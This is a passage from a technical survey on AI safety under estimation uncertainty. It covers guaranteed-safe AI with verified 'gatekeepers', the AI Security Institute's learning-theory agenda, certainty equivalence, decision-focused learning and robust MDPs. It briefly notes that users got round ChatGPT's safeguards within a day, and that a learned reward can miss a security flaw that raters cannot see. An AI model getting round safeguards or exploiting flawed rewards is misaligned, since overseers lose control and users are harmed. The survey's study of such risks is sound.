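In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney and Alemzadeh built the same concern into a definition of safety. They borrow from engineering the idea that safety means reducing both the *risk* of harm, which is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, and the epistemic uncertainty about those probabilities. A bad outcome counts as a harm only if the loss passes some threshold. A poorly chosen advertisement is usually not a safety matter, so ordinary risk minimisation is good enough for it.

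Machine learning normally minimises the average loss on the training examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where h is the model, m is the number of examples and L measures how far each prediction is from the truth. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the examples may come from the wrong distribution or miss whole regions of the data space. They add that a low average loss doesn't ensure good results when a system makes only a few decisions. For example, a diagnostic model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake on its first ten patients.

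Their remedies come from older branches of engineering. One is to choose the model whose shortfall against the best possible model is smallest in the worst plausible case. This is a form of robust optimisation, comparable to building a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Others are to use models that people can read, or to let the model hand a case to a person. They warn that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to when it should hand over a case, because that confidence can be very high in regions where there were no training examples.

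The definition depends on distinguishing risk from ignorance. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists reject this distinction and would assign a probability to everything. If those theorists are right, the second goal becomes part of the first, and designers need better probabilities rather than a separate kind of caution.

### What the model leaves out

In his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Thomas Dietterich drew a related distinction between *known unknowns*, which a system's model represents as uncertain, and *unknown unknowns*, which the model does not represent at all. A sepsis model with a margin of error around each transition probability deals with known unknowns. A contaminated batch of a drug that is harming patients is an unknown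 unknown if the model has no variable for it, and the margins around the existing probabilities were not designed to account for it.

Dietterich gives two reasons why a model cannot include everything. First, nobody can list all the conditions that an action depends on. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. Second, nobody can list all of an action's consequences. AI researchers have long known these as the *qualification problem* and the *ramification problem*.

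The other reason is that, as a rough rule, a learned model's error rate grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of data. The 750-state sepsis model already has about 14 million transition probabilities. Adding the result of one yes-or-no blood test would double the number of states and quadruple the number of probabilities, to 56 million, with no more records to estimate them from. A designer who models more of the world therefore also adds estimation error to the model.

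Dietterich also distrusts optimal plans at the edge of what the constraints allow, because he thinks the model is most likely to be wrong there. He contrasts optimisation with evolution, which selects organisms for survival, however inaccurate their internal models. Most of the research he recommends for known unknowns amounts to optimising against an imaginary adversary who can alter the model within a budget. For unknown unknowns, he suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs, learning causes rather than correlations, expanding the model, and keeping several methods for the same job.

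Dietterich's example of the last idea is SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic puzzles. On one benchmark it solved 92% of the problems within the time limit, against 80% for the best single solver. But he points out that combinations of learned models, unlike logic solvers, cannot check whether their answers are correct. A group of sepsis models trained on the same records could all be wrong at once, and nothing would reveal the error.

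### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme from this line of thought keeps Russell and colleagues' form of guarantee and tries to make φ trustworthy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes systems supply a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

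Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide this. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Even a good test record is weaker evidence than it seems. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with that failure rate would have a 37% chance of achieving the same record, and 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. The record also becomes out of date if other drivers learn to bully self-driving cars.

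The world model must represent its own uncertainty, both Bayesian, where the modeller can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and *Knightian*, where the modeller cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The lowest rank is having no world model and leaving the assumptions implicit in the training data. The next ranks, in ascending order, are a black-box simulator learned from data, learned causal models that people can test, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest rank is a specification that holds in every possible world, which needs no model. When the environment includes people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking the specification against each of a set of possible behaviours, rather than predicting what anyone will do.

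If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 0.001%. The problem of uncertainty remains, because ε is itself an estimate that someone has to justify.

Their definition says that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification. This is closer to Dietterich's position than it seems. It appears to require what he considers impossible, but a vague enough model can cover things that nobody listed. For example, a model that says only that the engine may or may not start allows for the potato without mentioning it. But vague models support weak guarantees, because a proof that must allow for everything may not rule out much.

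Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an AI needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a verifier has to exclude every dangerous plan, using a model that people can understand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict when the model has to include human beings. They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and probably the best argument for the approach, though explicit assumptions can still be inaccurate.

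### The British programmes in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that a verified "gatekeeper" could control AI in settings such as power grids, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind one. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

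The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million saved into mathematical tools for fleets of AI agents and says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The tools must still handle Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, but their first applications are in cybersecurity. *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect, listed £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building verified defences and £2 million to £3 million for a team attacking them, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

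Software is a sensible place to start, but it avoids much of the data problem, because φ then mostly describes a computer whose behaviour engineers already know, and very little of it comes from noisy records. Ammann still lists power grids, clinical trials and epidemics as possible applications, and the estimates will matter again there. She also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

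The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful models before release, has a research agenda that starts from how models learn rather than from proof. According to AISI's *Learning Theory*, training data determine a model's behaviour only on the small share of possible inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions fit the data but differ on other inputs, and the design of the network and its training determines which function the model learns. AISI wants a theory that predicts which one it will be.

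AISI also wants stronger guarantees. Learning theorists often measure *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. A typical guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But if an environment has traps, meaning states with no way back, one mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. AISI wants an algorithm that limits regret even with traps, and even when the true environment is not among the possibilities the learner considers. It says it knows of no prior work on this question. It also asks about methods that guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases, and how to limit the damage in the rest. AISI assumes that theory can catch up with practice, though it acknowledges a significant gap between how companies train models and how theorists describe training.

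In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though the announcement covered the institute as a whole, not this agenda specifically.

### How experts ranked the work

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security deserve funding. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. They excluded areas with fewer than three ratings on either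 question, which left 76.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Robustness to vague or shifting objectives | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 6 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
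| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 | 10–11 |

A quick reading of the ratings suggests that experts find uncertainty and robustness moderately interesting at best and would rather fund evaluations and monitoring. There are too few ratings to support a much stronger conclusion. Only four people rated uncertainty quantification, and a one-point change in one person's importance score could have moved the area as high as 28th or as low as 43rd. Four of the top five areas, and all of the bottom four, had only three or four ratings per question, as expected when small samples produce extreme averages. A funder who simply backed the top-ranked areas would face the optimizer's curse, because the highest scores are likely to be overestimates.

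The survey's design also put research on data uncertainty at a disadvantage. Respondents chose which categories to rate, so different people scored different areas, and the survey concentrated on large language models. Safe reinforcement learning for other systems, the area closest to sepsis policies and robots, got too few ratings to appear in the results. A two-year, $10 million test of tractability disadvantages slow theoretical work, as O'Brien and colleagues partly acknowledge. Experts also disagreed more about verifiable and robust architectures than about any other area. Some were enthusiastic and others thought the area close to worthless, which produced a middling average.

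### Whether the goal is the bigger problem

All of this work could succeed and still produce a dangerous system. AISI notes that a policy that is perfectly robust and generalises perfectly is still dangerous if its objective conflicts with human values. With more accurate estimates about floors, the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt would only do the wrong thing more efficiently. On this view, noisy parameters are secondary, and safety research should concentrate on specifying what people want.

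The objection holds for goals that designers write by hand, but a chatbot's goal comes mostly from a learned reward model, so it is itself an estimate and the same tools may apply. AISI asks whether researchers who cannot identify the true reward R\* exactly can still find upper and lower limits for it that are close enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest that a system has a reason to avoid large side effects if it is unsure of its reward and assumes that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good.

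How well this reply works depends on the source of the error. Suppose raters compare computer programs and cannot see a security flaw that some of them contain. A reward that penalises the flaw and a reward that ignores it can then fit the ratings equally well, however many programs people compare. Limits based on the usual standard errors would narrow as comparisons accumulated, and could easily narrow around the reward that ignores the flaw. The range of plausible rewards can protect against this error only if it includes the reward that penalises the flaw, and designers would need a reason other than the ratings to include it.

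## The view that good estimates can be used as they are

The simplest response to noisy estimates is to optimise on them as they are and focus on getting more and better data. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. They fit a model to past behaviour, then design the controller as if the model were exactly true. Operations researchers call it *estimate-then-optimise*, and in an MDP it produces the plug-in policy. Its supporters accept that estimates are wrong and that the values predicted for the chosen decisions tend to be too high. They argue that a decision based on slightly wrong numbers is usually almost as good as the best one, and that protecting against the errors can do more harm than the errors themselves.

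### Why small errors cost little

Suppose a factory that makes x units of a product earns a profit of 2θx − x², where θ measures demand. The best output is x = θ, which earns θ². If θ is really 1 but the factory estimates it at 1.1, it makes 1.1 units and earns 0.99 instead of 1. The estimation error of 0.1 reduces profit by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 would reduce it by only 0.0001.

The same thing happens near any smooth optimum. Let Z(x) be the true cost of decision x, x\* the best decision and x̂ the chosen one. If x\* lies away from any limit, the slope of Z there is zero, so the leading term of the loss is the quadratic one:

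Z(x̂) − Z(x\*) ≈ ½ (x̂ − x\*)ᵀ H (x̂ − x\*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the cost curves. If a parameter error of size ε moves the decision by an amount proportional to ε, the loss is proportional to ε². Estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n with n observations, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times more data makes the error ten times smaller and the loss a hundred times smaller.

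Estimation errors affect the predicted profit much more than the profit actually earned. The factory's predicted profit was 1.21 and its actual profit was 0.99, a shortfall of 0.22, although a perfect estimate would have raised the actual profit by only 0.01. The argument for using good estimates as they are also depends on the curvature, H. If H is 1,000 in a problem with one decision variable, moving the decision 0.1 away from the optimum worsens the objective by 5.

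### Controllers built on an estimated model

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved such a result for a standard control problem. The state xₜ, such as a vehicle's position and speed, evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where uₜ is the control, such as the force on the vehicle, and wₜ is random noise. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, which penalises deviations and effort. If A and B are known, engineers can compute a matrix K for which uₜ = Kxₜ is the best controller.

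The theorem assumes that the engineer observes the full state and knows Q and R, that every deviation and every effort adds to the cost, and that the noise is Gaussian and independent over time. The system must also be controllable, so some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. If the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the cost under certainty equivalence is at most Cε² higher than under the best controller, where C depends on the true system. In the proof, the error in K is at most proportional to ε, and the extra cost is quadratic in that error.

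In a one-dimensional example where A, B, Q, R and the noise variance all equal 1, the lowest possible average cost is 1.618. An engineer who estimates A as 1.1 gets a cost 1.3% above this minimum, and one who estimates it as 1.2 gets a cost 5.2% above it, so doubling the error quadruples the excess cost.

An earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for errors in the model, has a guaranteed extra cost proportional to ε, compared with ε² for certainty equivalence. With N observations, these guarantees shrink as 1/√N and 1/N respectively. But certainty equivalence needs a much smaller ε to guarantee that the system is stable. Its bound also grows with the 15th power of a quantity that measures the size of the system's matrices, while the robust bound grows with the square, so doubling that quantity multiplies the first bound by about 33,000 and the second by 4. Mania and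 colleagues say that a longer formula could improve these powers, but they still conclude that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate, as Dean and colleagues' experiments had suggested.

### Planning in an estimated MDP

For MDPs, the strongest result in favour of the plug-in policy comes from Agarwal and colleagues. They assume finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of at least one half, and N independent samples of every state–action pair. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. For any ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), the plug-in policy is within ε of the best possible value in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

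N ≥ cγ log(c|S||A| / ((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where c is a fixed constant. For ε up to 1, no method can guarantee this accuracy in every MDP with substantially fewer samples. The plug-in policy is therefore *minimax optimal*: a cleverer algorithm could reduce the worst-case data requirement by a logarithmic factor at most.

N barely depends on the number of states, even though each state–action pair has |S| transition probabilities to estimate. Planning uses those probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, and their individual errors largely cancel in that average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an argument from the simulation lemma would require |S|/(1 − γ) times as much data, or 75,000 times as much for 750 states and γ = 0.99. Designers can therefore find a good policy with far less data than they would need for an accurate model.

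The proof must account for the optimizer's curse, because the policy depends on the same random samples as the model used to evaluate it. Agarwal and colleagues compare the model with an altered one in which a chosen state leads only to itself, so that the altered model's values don't depend on the samples from that state.

Even the best possible data requirement can be very large. With γ = 0.99, coming within 1% of the maximum value of 100 takes about a million samples per state-action pair, before constants and logarithms. The bound on the loss also shrinks only as 1/√N, because the theorem must hold even for MDPs whose best actions are so nearly tied that they are hard to tell apart from the samples.

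### Lam's theorem

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that in large samples the usual modifications to empirical optimisation don't improve it. Empirical optimisation picks the decision with the lowest average cost over n observations. Modified methods, such as regularisation and distributionally robust optimisation, have an adjustable setting λ and are identical to empirical optimisation when λ = 0. *Regularisation* adds λ times a penalty on extreme decisions. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst average cost over all probability distributions within a distance λ of the data.

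Lam assumes independent observations from one distribution, a fixed number of decision variables, and a smooth true cost. The chosen decision must vary smoothly with the data and λ, and λ must shrink to zero as n grows. The modification must also move the decision in a direction that affects the cost. Limits on the decision are allowed if those that bind at the true optimum also bind at the chosen decision.

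Under these assumptions x̂ − x\* is approximately Y/√n + λK, where Y is normally distributed noise with mean zero and K is the direction of the push. For a single decision variable, the quadratic formula then gives

loss ≈ ½H (Y²/n + λ²K² + 2λKY/√n).

Y²/n is the baseline's loss. The λ²K² term is always positive, and the last term averages zero but makes the loss more variable. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both added terms become negligible. If it shrinks more slowly, λ²K² dominates. If it shrinks at exactly 1/√n, the modified method is worse on average and more variable. For example, if n = 100, Y has variance 1 and λK = 0.1, the average loss doubles.

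The same holds for any measure of dissatisfaction that rises with the loss at a constant or increasing rate, such as the loss squared, so a designer who especially dislikes large losses has no reason to modify the method either. Lam also applies the theorem to plug-in methods with estimated parameters. The theorem is consistent with the fact that regularisation can improve a regression, because that improvement in the average loss is of order 1/n², which is negligible beside a loss of order 1/n.

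Lam compares only the quality of decisions. A robust method can also supply an upper bound on the true cost that holds with, say, 95% confidence, and he accepts that someone making a high-stakes decision may want one. The theorem shows only that designers with large samples should not expect the method to improve their decision as well.

### Two accepted corrections

Supporters of plain estimates have no objection to improving them. One way is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards a common mean. If the true values of the options vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has standard error s, the corrected estimate is

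m + (V − m) τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose that true survival rates across treatments have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation τ of 5 percentage points. A small study estimates treatment A's survival rate at 80% with a standard error of 10 points, and a large one estimates B's at 77% with a standard error of 2. Shrinkage lowers the estimates to 72% for A and 76% for B, so B becomes the better choice. If the standard errors were equal, shrinkage would change the estimates but not their ranking.

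Designers usually have to estimate m and τ from the same data. Even so, the James–Stein method of shrinking estimates towards their mean lowers the total squared error on average, whatever the true values are, if there are four or more estimates and they are equally precise and normally distributed. It can still underrate an exceptional treatment. Lam notes that shrinkage can improve on plain optimisation when a designer must solve many separate problems at once.

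The other correction is to estimate a policy's value on data not used to choose it, as the catalogue researchers did. This gives a less biased forecast for the chosen policy without changing the choice. If designers compare many policies on the same fresh data and keep the best, its estimate is again subject to the optimizer's curse.

### When the best choice jumps

The quadratic argument assumes that a small error changes the decision only slightly. But a doctor either gives a drug or doesn't, and the solution of a linear program can jump from one corner of the allowed region to another. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that the average loss can still be quadratic when the decision jumps. An error of size ε changes the decision only if the true costs lie within about ε of a boundary where two corners tie. If costs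 vary smoothly from case to case, the share of cases this close to a boundary is proportional to ε. In those cases the two corners are nearly equally good, so choosing the wrong one causes a loss proportional to ε. The average loss is therefore proportional to ε².

In tests on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, loss grew approximately as the square of the error. On logarithmic scales, the slope of loss against error ranged from 1.980 to 2.016, where an exactly quadratic law gives 2.

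This answers much of the objection about jumps, but only for errors in the objective. The theorem assumes that the constraints are known exactly, while the errors in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's fragile linear programs were in the constraints. The theorem also describes an average over many cases, and the loss from a single decision near a boundary can be proportional to ε.

More data also helps quickly in the three-state example, which has only two actions. When the true p is 0.4, going from 20 records to 80 cuts the chance of picking the worse action from 19% to about 3%, and the average loss from 0.18 to about 0.03.

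### Estimating first or training for the decision

Another objection is that designers train the model to predict accurately when they should train it to produce good decisions. If a clinic treats every patient whose risk exceeds 10%, it doesn't matter whether the model confuses a risk of 60% with one of 80%, but an ordinary accuracy measure still penalises that error. Liu (2026) argues in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that more accurate predictions do not, in general, produce better decisions. Decision-focused learning instead picks the model whose decisions would have worked best on past data.

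Whether it is better to estimate first and then optimize depends on whether the family of models contains the true one. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the three approaches for smooth, nonlinear costs and large, independent samples. If the family contains the true model, estimating first is better in the strong sense that its loss is no more likely than that of the other approaches to exceed any given threshold. This is because the loss is quadratic in the parameter error, and maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, makes that error as small as possible in large samples. If the family does not contain the true model, the ranking reverses.

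No real model is exactly right, but a small error in the model does not by itself rule out estimating first. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a gradual transition between estimating first and training for the decision as the model becomes less accurate. The paper splits the loss into a floor that no amount of data removes, a term that shrinks as 1/√n and a term that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size. Training for the decision never has a higher floor than estimating first, and its 1/√n term is zero. Estimating first can have a smaller 1/n term, and does when the model is nearly right. When the model is wrong and the sample is large, most of the remaining loss is the floor, which weakens the case for collecting more data.

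Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, give an example in which estimating first clearly works better than training on the decisions. The decision is either −1 or 1, and its average cost is the decision multiplied by an observed number x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The designer knows this relationship except for the threshold θ at which the best decision switches, whose true value is 0. Using a threshold of θ instead of 0 adds a loss of θ²/2 on average. Estimating θ by least squares from n records gives an average loss of σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the recorded costs. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, this loss shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with n^(−2/3) for training on the decisions. Every θ between two neighbouring recorded values of x gives the same decisions on the past records, so training on those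 decisions discards information. However, if cases where the two decisions have nearly equal average costs can be arbitrarily common, both methods are guaranteed only the slower 1/√n rate.

Training for the decision is also harder to compute. In *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, Wan and Liu (2026) explain that in linear programs a tiny change in the predictions usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the model. They propose a substitute loss measure that avoids this. In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) argue that accuracy and good decisions do not inherently conflict. Their method starts from the ordinary squared-error signal and removes the parts of the error that cannot affect the decision.

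The same idea can guide data collection, where this camp wants the effort to go. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing what to observe next based on the decision the data will inform. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested a related rule on a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours. They simulated more price scenarios for the cases where price uncertainty could change the decision, which reduced the loss by 30.8% compared with simulating the same number for every case.

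### Rare actions and small samples

All of these results require small estimation errors, and past records often aren't enough to ensure that for every action. 10,000 records of one treatment don't make up for having only four of another, and this kind of gap misled the catalogue company about its best customers. Supporters can fairly reply that the company needed an experiment rather than a more cautious algorithm, but a hospital may not be able to run one.

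Small samples are a problem even when every action is common. Lam points out that in some inventory problems, one modified method beats plain optimisation at every sample size and for every possible parameter value. The number of parameters also matters. When the objective is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, Lam's formulas give an average loss of d/(2n) for d parameters and n records. With ten parameters and 1,000 records, the average loss is 0.005. The approximation behind the formula fails if there are more parameters than records. Lam recommends regularisation for some of these problems, where only a few parameters matter.

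### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers often can't observe the state of a system, so they estimate it from noisy measurements and give the estimate to the controller that would be best if the state were known. This combination is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic and the model is exact. A continuous-time controller of this type has a guaranteed safety margin when it receives the true state. The system stays stable even if the control acts with only a little over half its intended strength, or with far more than intended. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that there is no guaranteed margin when the controller uses estimated states.

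Doyle's example has two state variables, one measurement and one control. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to effort, σ the strength of the random disturbances, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the control acts with m times its intended strength, stability requires at least that

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, the system is stable only if m lies between about 0.88 and 1.06. With q = σ = 10,000, a control 0.01% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable, so deviations grow without limit. Increasing q and σ further shrinks the margin toward zero.

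Mania and colleagues extended their ε² result to controllers that use estimated states, and this result is compatible with Doyle's. For any one system that meets their conditions, the loss is quadratic in the error once the error is small enough, but no single threshold works for all systems. In Doyle's example, the error may have to be below one part in ten thousand. The threshold depends on the true A and B, so an engineer who has only estimates of them can't be sure the error is below it. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

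## The view that a system should be safe for every plausible parameter

Certainty equivalence works well when the estimation errors are small enough, but an engineer who has only the estimates may not know how large the errors are. *Robust optimisation* does not require the engineer to know this. The engineer collects every parameter value that is plausible given the data into an *uncertainty set*, then picks the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set.

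A linear program shows the idea in its simplest form. Suppose a plan must satisfy Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ b, and the designer knows each coefficient aᵢ only to within δᵢ. In the worst case every term falls by δᵢ|xᵢ|, so the robust version of the constraint is

Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ δᵢ|xᵢ| ≥ b.

A constraint that must hold for every plausible parameter is hard to satisfy with large terms that nearly cancel, as in the PILOT4 problem, so the solver has to find a plan with smaller terms. The problem is still a linear program, with a few extra variables to represent the absolute values of the terms.

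In an MDP, the uncertain parameters are mainly transition probabilities, which affect the value in a more complicated way. Most of this section is about how to find the worst case in an MDP and what designers must assume to make the calculation possible.

### The robust decision problem

Let R(π, P) be the value of policy π from a given start when the transition probabilities are P, and let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set. The robust problem is

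max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

This view can be described as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the transition probabilities in 𝒫 that make it perform worst. The adversary, which many authors call nature, is only a device for calculating the worst case, so the environment need not be hostile.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee. Let z be the best worst-case value, found by solving the problem. If the true probabilities lie in 𝒫, the robust policy is worth at least z. So if the method of building 𝒫 captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the policy is worth at least z with probability at least 95%, a result that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. The optimizer's curse doesn't undermine this guarantee, because when 𝒫 contains the true probabilities, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its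 true value. This holds for every policy at once, including the one the designer picks after looking at the data.

### Building an uncertainty set from counts

Suppose the records contain n instances of an action taken in some state, and p̂ is the resulting estimate of the next-state probabilities. The designer needs a set of distributions around p̂ that probably contains the true one.

*Intervals* give each transition probability its own range, such as a 95% confidence interval. In the three-state example, action 1 led to the good state in 11 of its 20 records, so the 95% Wilson interval for p runs from 0.34 to 0.74.

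An *L1 ball* limits the total error instead. It contains every distribution p for which the absolute differences Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| add up to at most ε. With k possible next states, a standard inequality shows that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if

ε = √( (2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) ).

A *Kullback–Leibler ball* contains every p for which D(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂(s′) ln(p̂(s′)/p(s′)) is at most β. The drop in log-likelihood when p replaces p̂ is n times this divergence, so the ball contains the distributions under which the records are nearly as likely as under the best estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), derived such sets from transition counts and suggested setting β by resampling or by a large-sample approximation. For the 20 records, the approximation gives β = 0.096 and a range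 for p of 0.34 to 0.75, almost the same as the interval.

The shape of the set matters a lot when an action has many possible next states, though hardly at all when it has only two. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Suppose an action has 100 possible next states, each with a probability estimated at 1% from 1,000 records. Half of the states are good and half are bad. The adversary will move as much probability as the set allows from the good states to the bad ones.

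| 95% uncertainty set | Probability that the adversary can move |
|---|---|
| Separate interval for each next state | 31 points |
| L1 ball | 19 points |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 17 points |
| One interval for the bad half as a whole | 3 points |

Separate intervals let the adversary raise all 50 bad probabilities to their upper limits together, although random errors would mostly offset each other. The two balls rule out some of these combinations. The separate intervals also contain the whole true distribution less than 95% of the time, since about five of the 100 will miss. The last row is the smallest because it covers only one question. The designer can't ask that question in advance, because the values determine which next states are bad, and nobody knows the values until the problem is solved.

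Sparse data can make the set of plausible parameters too large to be useful. Drudi and colleagues' sepsis model had some 750 possible next states and, on average, at most 16 records per combination of state and action. The L1 formula gives a radius of about 8 for these numbers, but two distributions can never differ by more than 2. The set therefore contains every distribution, including one in which the treatment kills every patient. A treatment would need 262 records in a given state before the set excluded any distribution. A designer can get smaller sets by allowing only next states that appear in the records, but this assumes that no others can occur.

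### One step of robust value iteration

Assume for now that the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, from a set 𝒫(s, a) for each. The best worst-case value then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum, and robust value iteration solves it in the same way.

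One such step might involve a sepsis patient, where value is the probability of survival, without discounting. Doctors gave treatment A to patients in this state 40 times. With four possible next states and 95% confidence, the L1 radius is 0.53.

| Next state | Current value | Estimated probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stable | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
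| Deteriorating | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

To find the worst distribution, the algorithm sorts the next states by value. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another uses two units of the radius, one for the decrease and one for the increase, so the adversary can move 0.265 in total. It moves all of this to the state with the lowest value, taking it first from the state with the highest value and, once that state has none left, from the next highest. Here the adversary takes all 0.25 from "discharged" and the remaining 0.015 from "stable", which lowers the value of treatment A from 0.71 to 0.45.

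Treatment B looks slightly worse on the estimates, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15 and a value of 0.65. But it has 400 records, so its radius is only 0.17 and its worst-case value is 0.57. The plug-in policy picks A and the robust policy picks B. A could still be the better treatment, but the data don't rule out that it is much worse than B.

The algorithm repeats this for every state, then starts the next round with the new values. When γ is below 1, each round still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If another round would change no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the current values are within ε of the solution.

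Kullback–Leibler balls need a slightly different calculation, in which the algorithm finds a single unknown number by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that the extra computation compared with ordinary value iteration grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, and concluded that robustness adds practically no computation.

Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs efficiently, but Grand-Clément's linear program for robust MDPs is too large to be practical. It has separate variables for every policy that picks one action per state. For the sepsis model, with 716 states and 25 actions, the number of such policies has about a thousand digits.

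### Why general uncertainty sets are hard

Without the assumption of separate choices, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this with an example that amounts to a traveller moving between towns. The traveller makes no decisions and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities, using only existing roads, to keep the traveller away for as long as possible. The adversary's choices for different towns are linked because, for each town, the probabilities of moving there from all towns must sum to 1.

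Under that condition, the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of towns, N. The discounted reward therefore can't fall below 1/(1 − γᴺ), and the adversary can push it that low only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once. Deciding whether a network has such a round trip is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly on every network. Finding the worst case would show whether such a trip exists, so finding the worst case is NP-hard too.

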